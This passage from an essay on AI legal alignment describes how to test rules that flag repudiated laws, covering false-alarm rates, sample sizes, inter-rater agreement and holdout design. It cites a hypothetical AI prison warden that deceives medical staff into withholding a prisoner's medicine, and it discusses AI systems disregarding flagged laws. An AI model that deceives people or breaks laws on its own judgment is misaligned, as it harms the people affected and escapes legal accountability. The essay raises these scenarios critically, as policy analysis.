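For at least half of the flags to be correct in the first example, the rule could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of the laws that were not repudiated. The classifier that On the Books trained on North Carolina's statutes was within that limit, at roughly 0.15%. Wrongly flagging 10% of the same statute book would have produced about 29,500 errors. But the classifier had a much easier task because it looked for explicit wording. Many of its mistakes were laws that used the word "white" in some other sense.

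The 1% in the example is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of all laws later generations repudiate. Confirmed Jim Crow laws make up about 0.65% of North Carolina's total, but that figure excludes Jim Crow laws the classifier missed and laws that were unjust in other ways.

Flags are still useful when the base rate is low. In the example, a flag raises the chance that a law will be repudiated from 1% to 7.5%, while a law without a flag has only about a 0.2% chance. This justifies looking at flagged laws more closely, but not automatically setting their weight near zero, since more than nine in ten of them will never be repudiated.

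### A sounder test

A better test would begin with a public document that fixes each rule before anyone scores a law. It would give the exact formula, the threshold, the date to use for judge-made law, and what counts as a burden. It would also name one main rule, so that the researchers could not later choose whichever of thirty rules did best and present it as the main one.

The laws would then come from random samples of statute books in several countries, with known injustices and known reforms added and reported separately. Sampling several countries matters because American laws share a constitution, a language and many borrowed phrases. To get a varied set of cases for their study of how language models respond to defective rules, Pattison and colleagues crossed the reasons a rule might not deserve compliance with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and set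 targets for each combination. A study of statutes could do the same with countries, periods and subjects. But it should keep debatable cases, which they removed, because a discounting rule is most needed where people disagree.

The sample would have to be large. Estimating a hit rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 repudiated laws. At a base rate of 1%, a purely random sample would need about 6,000 statutes to include that many, so the known injustices have to come from a separate list. Estimating a false alarm rate of about 10% to within 2 points takes about 900 ordinary laws. These figures assume independent cases, so a sample with many copied statutes would need to be larger. Digitized statute books make such a sample much easier to collect than it used to be. The North Carolina project's 2023 case study, *On the Books*, reported an expansion to two more states.

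Two blinded scorers would then record each law's features separately, and the study should report how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of laws on which the scorers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each scorer flags 10% of laws and they agree on 90%. That sounds impressive, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. Low agreement would show that the rule is too vague for its results to mean much. The historical table gives some reason to expect trouble, since 16 of its 56 marks are disputed.

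Researchers would also need to set some cases aside while developing the rules and score them only at the end. Holding out whole countries is safer than holding out a random half of the statutes, which would not be enough because a law in one half may have a near copy in the other. But Bailey and colleagues warn that a held-out sample offers little protection if researchers keep trying new models on it or had access to the full data from the start. Holding out South Africa, for example, would offer little protection if the researchers already knew the history of apartheid.

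Only future data is fully hidden from the people designing a rule. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Researchers could do the same with laws by publishing scores for a random sample of this year's statutes and letting later readers judge the laws. The final result would take a generation or more, though repeals and court rulings would give earlier hints.

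A rule that passes all these tests could still fail once people use it. Lobbyists who knew that a rule penalized self-interested drafting could hand their bill to a friendly legislator. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests of whether AI systems comply with the law, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They recommend supplementing such tests with deliberate attempts to defeat them. For a discounting rule, this could mean asking experienced legislative drafters to write an oppressive law that the rule fails to discount.

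### What each mistake costs

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a law is flagged. If the law is only given less weight as evidence, a mistake usually does modest harm. For example, discounting the Quay Trading Act only lowered the estimated chance that residents wanted a closed trade, and a survey or a public meeting could correct that estimate. The harm grows if the rule discounts many good laws, because the lost evidence adds up.

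A flag that permits a system to break the law is far more dangerous. O'Keefe (2025) describes a hypothetical AI prison warden that tricks medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner loses much of his sight and may have nobody to sue, because the warden isn't a legal person and the state is immune. The United States Constitution's 1791 ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids such treatment. Women, enslaved people and many poor men could not vote in 1791, so a strict test of franchise breadth would flag the ban, and a warden permitted to ignore flagged laws could ignore it.

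At the base rate in the earlier example, each correct flag comes with about 12 wrong ones. If every flag led to noncompliance, the policy would do more good than harm only if obeying a bad law were, on average, more than about 12 times as harmful as breaking an acceptable one. That is easy to believe of a law that returns people to slavery, but not of a law on fish markets. Whether to disobey a flagged law therefore depends on how severe its effects are, which a rule based only on how lawmakers passed it cannot measure.

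Boeglin suggests a less drastic way to loosen compliance, in which AI systems could be "rule-guided" without being "rule-governed", a distinction he takes from the computer scientist Henry Prakken. Such a system would focus on avoiding serious violations of laws that carry real penalties and that officials regularly enforce. This approach makes sense for trivial or forgotten regulations, but it would not help with the worst laws, which often carry heavy penalties, as the Fugitive Slave Act did.

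Developers can also stay out of a country altogether. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* (2026), Boeglin says a developer might reasonably refuse to align its systems with the laws of a jurisdiction whose values it rejects, just as some technology companies already withhold products from certain countries. The open-competition test judges a whole regime at once, so it suits this choice better than it suits decisions about single statutes. But withdrawal would also deny the service to the people the regime persecutes.
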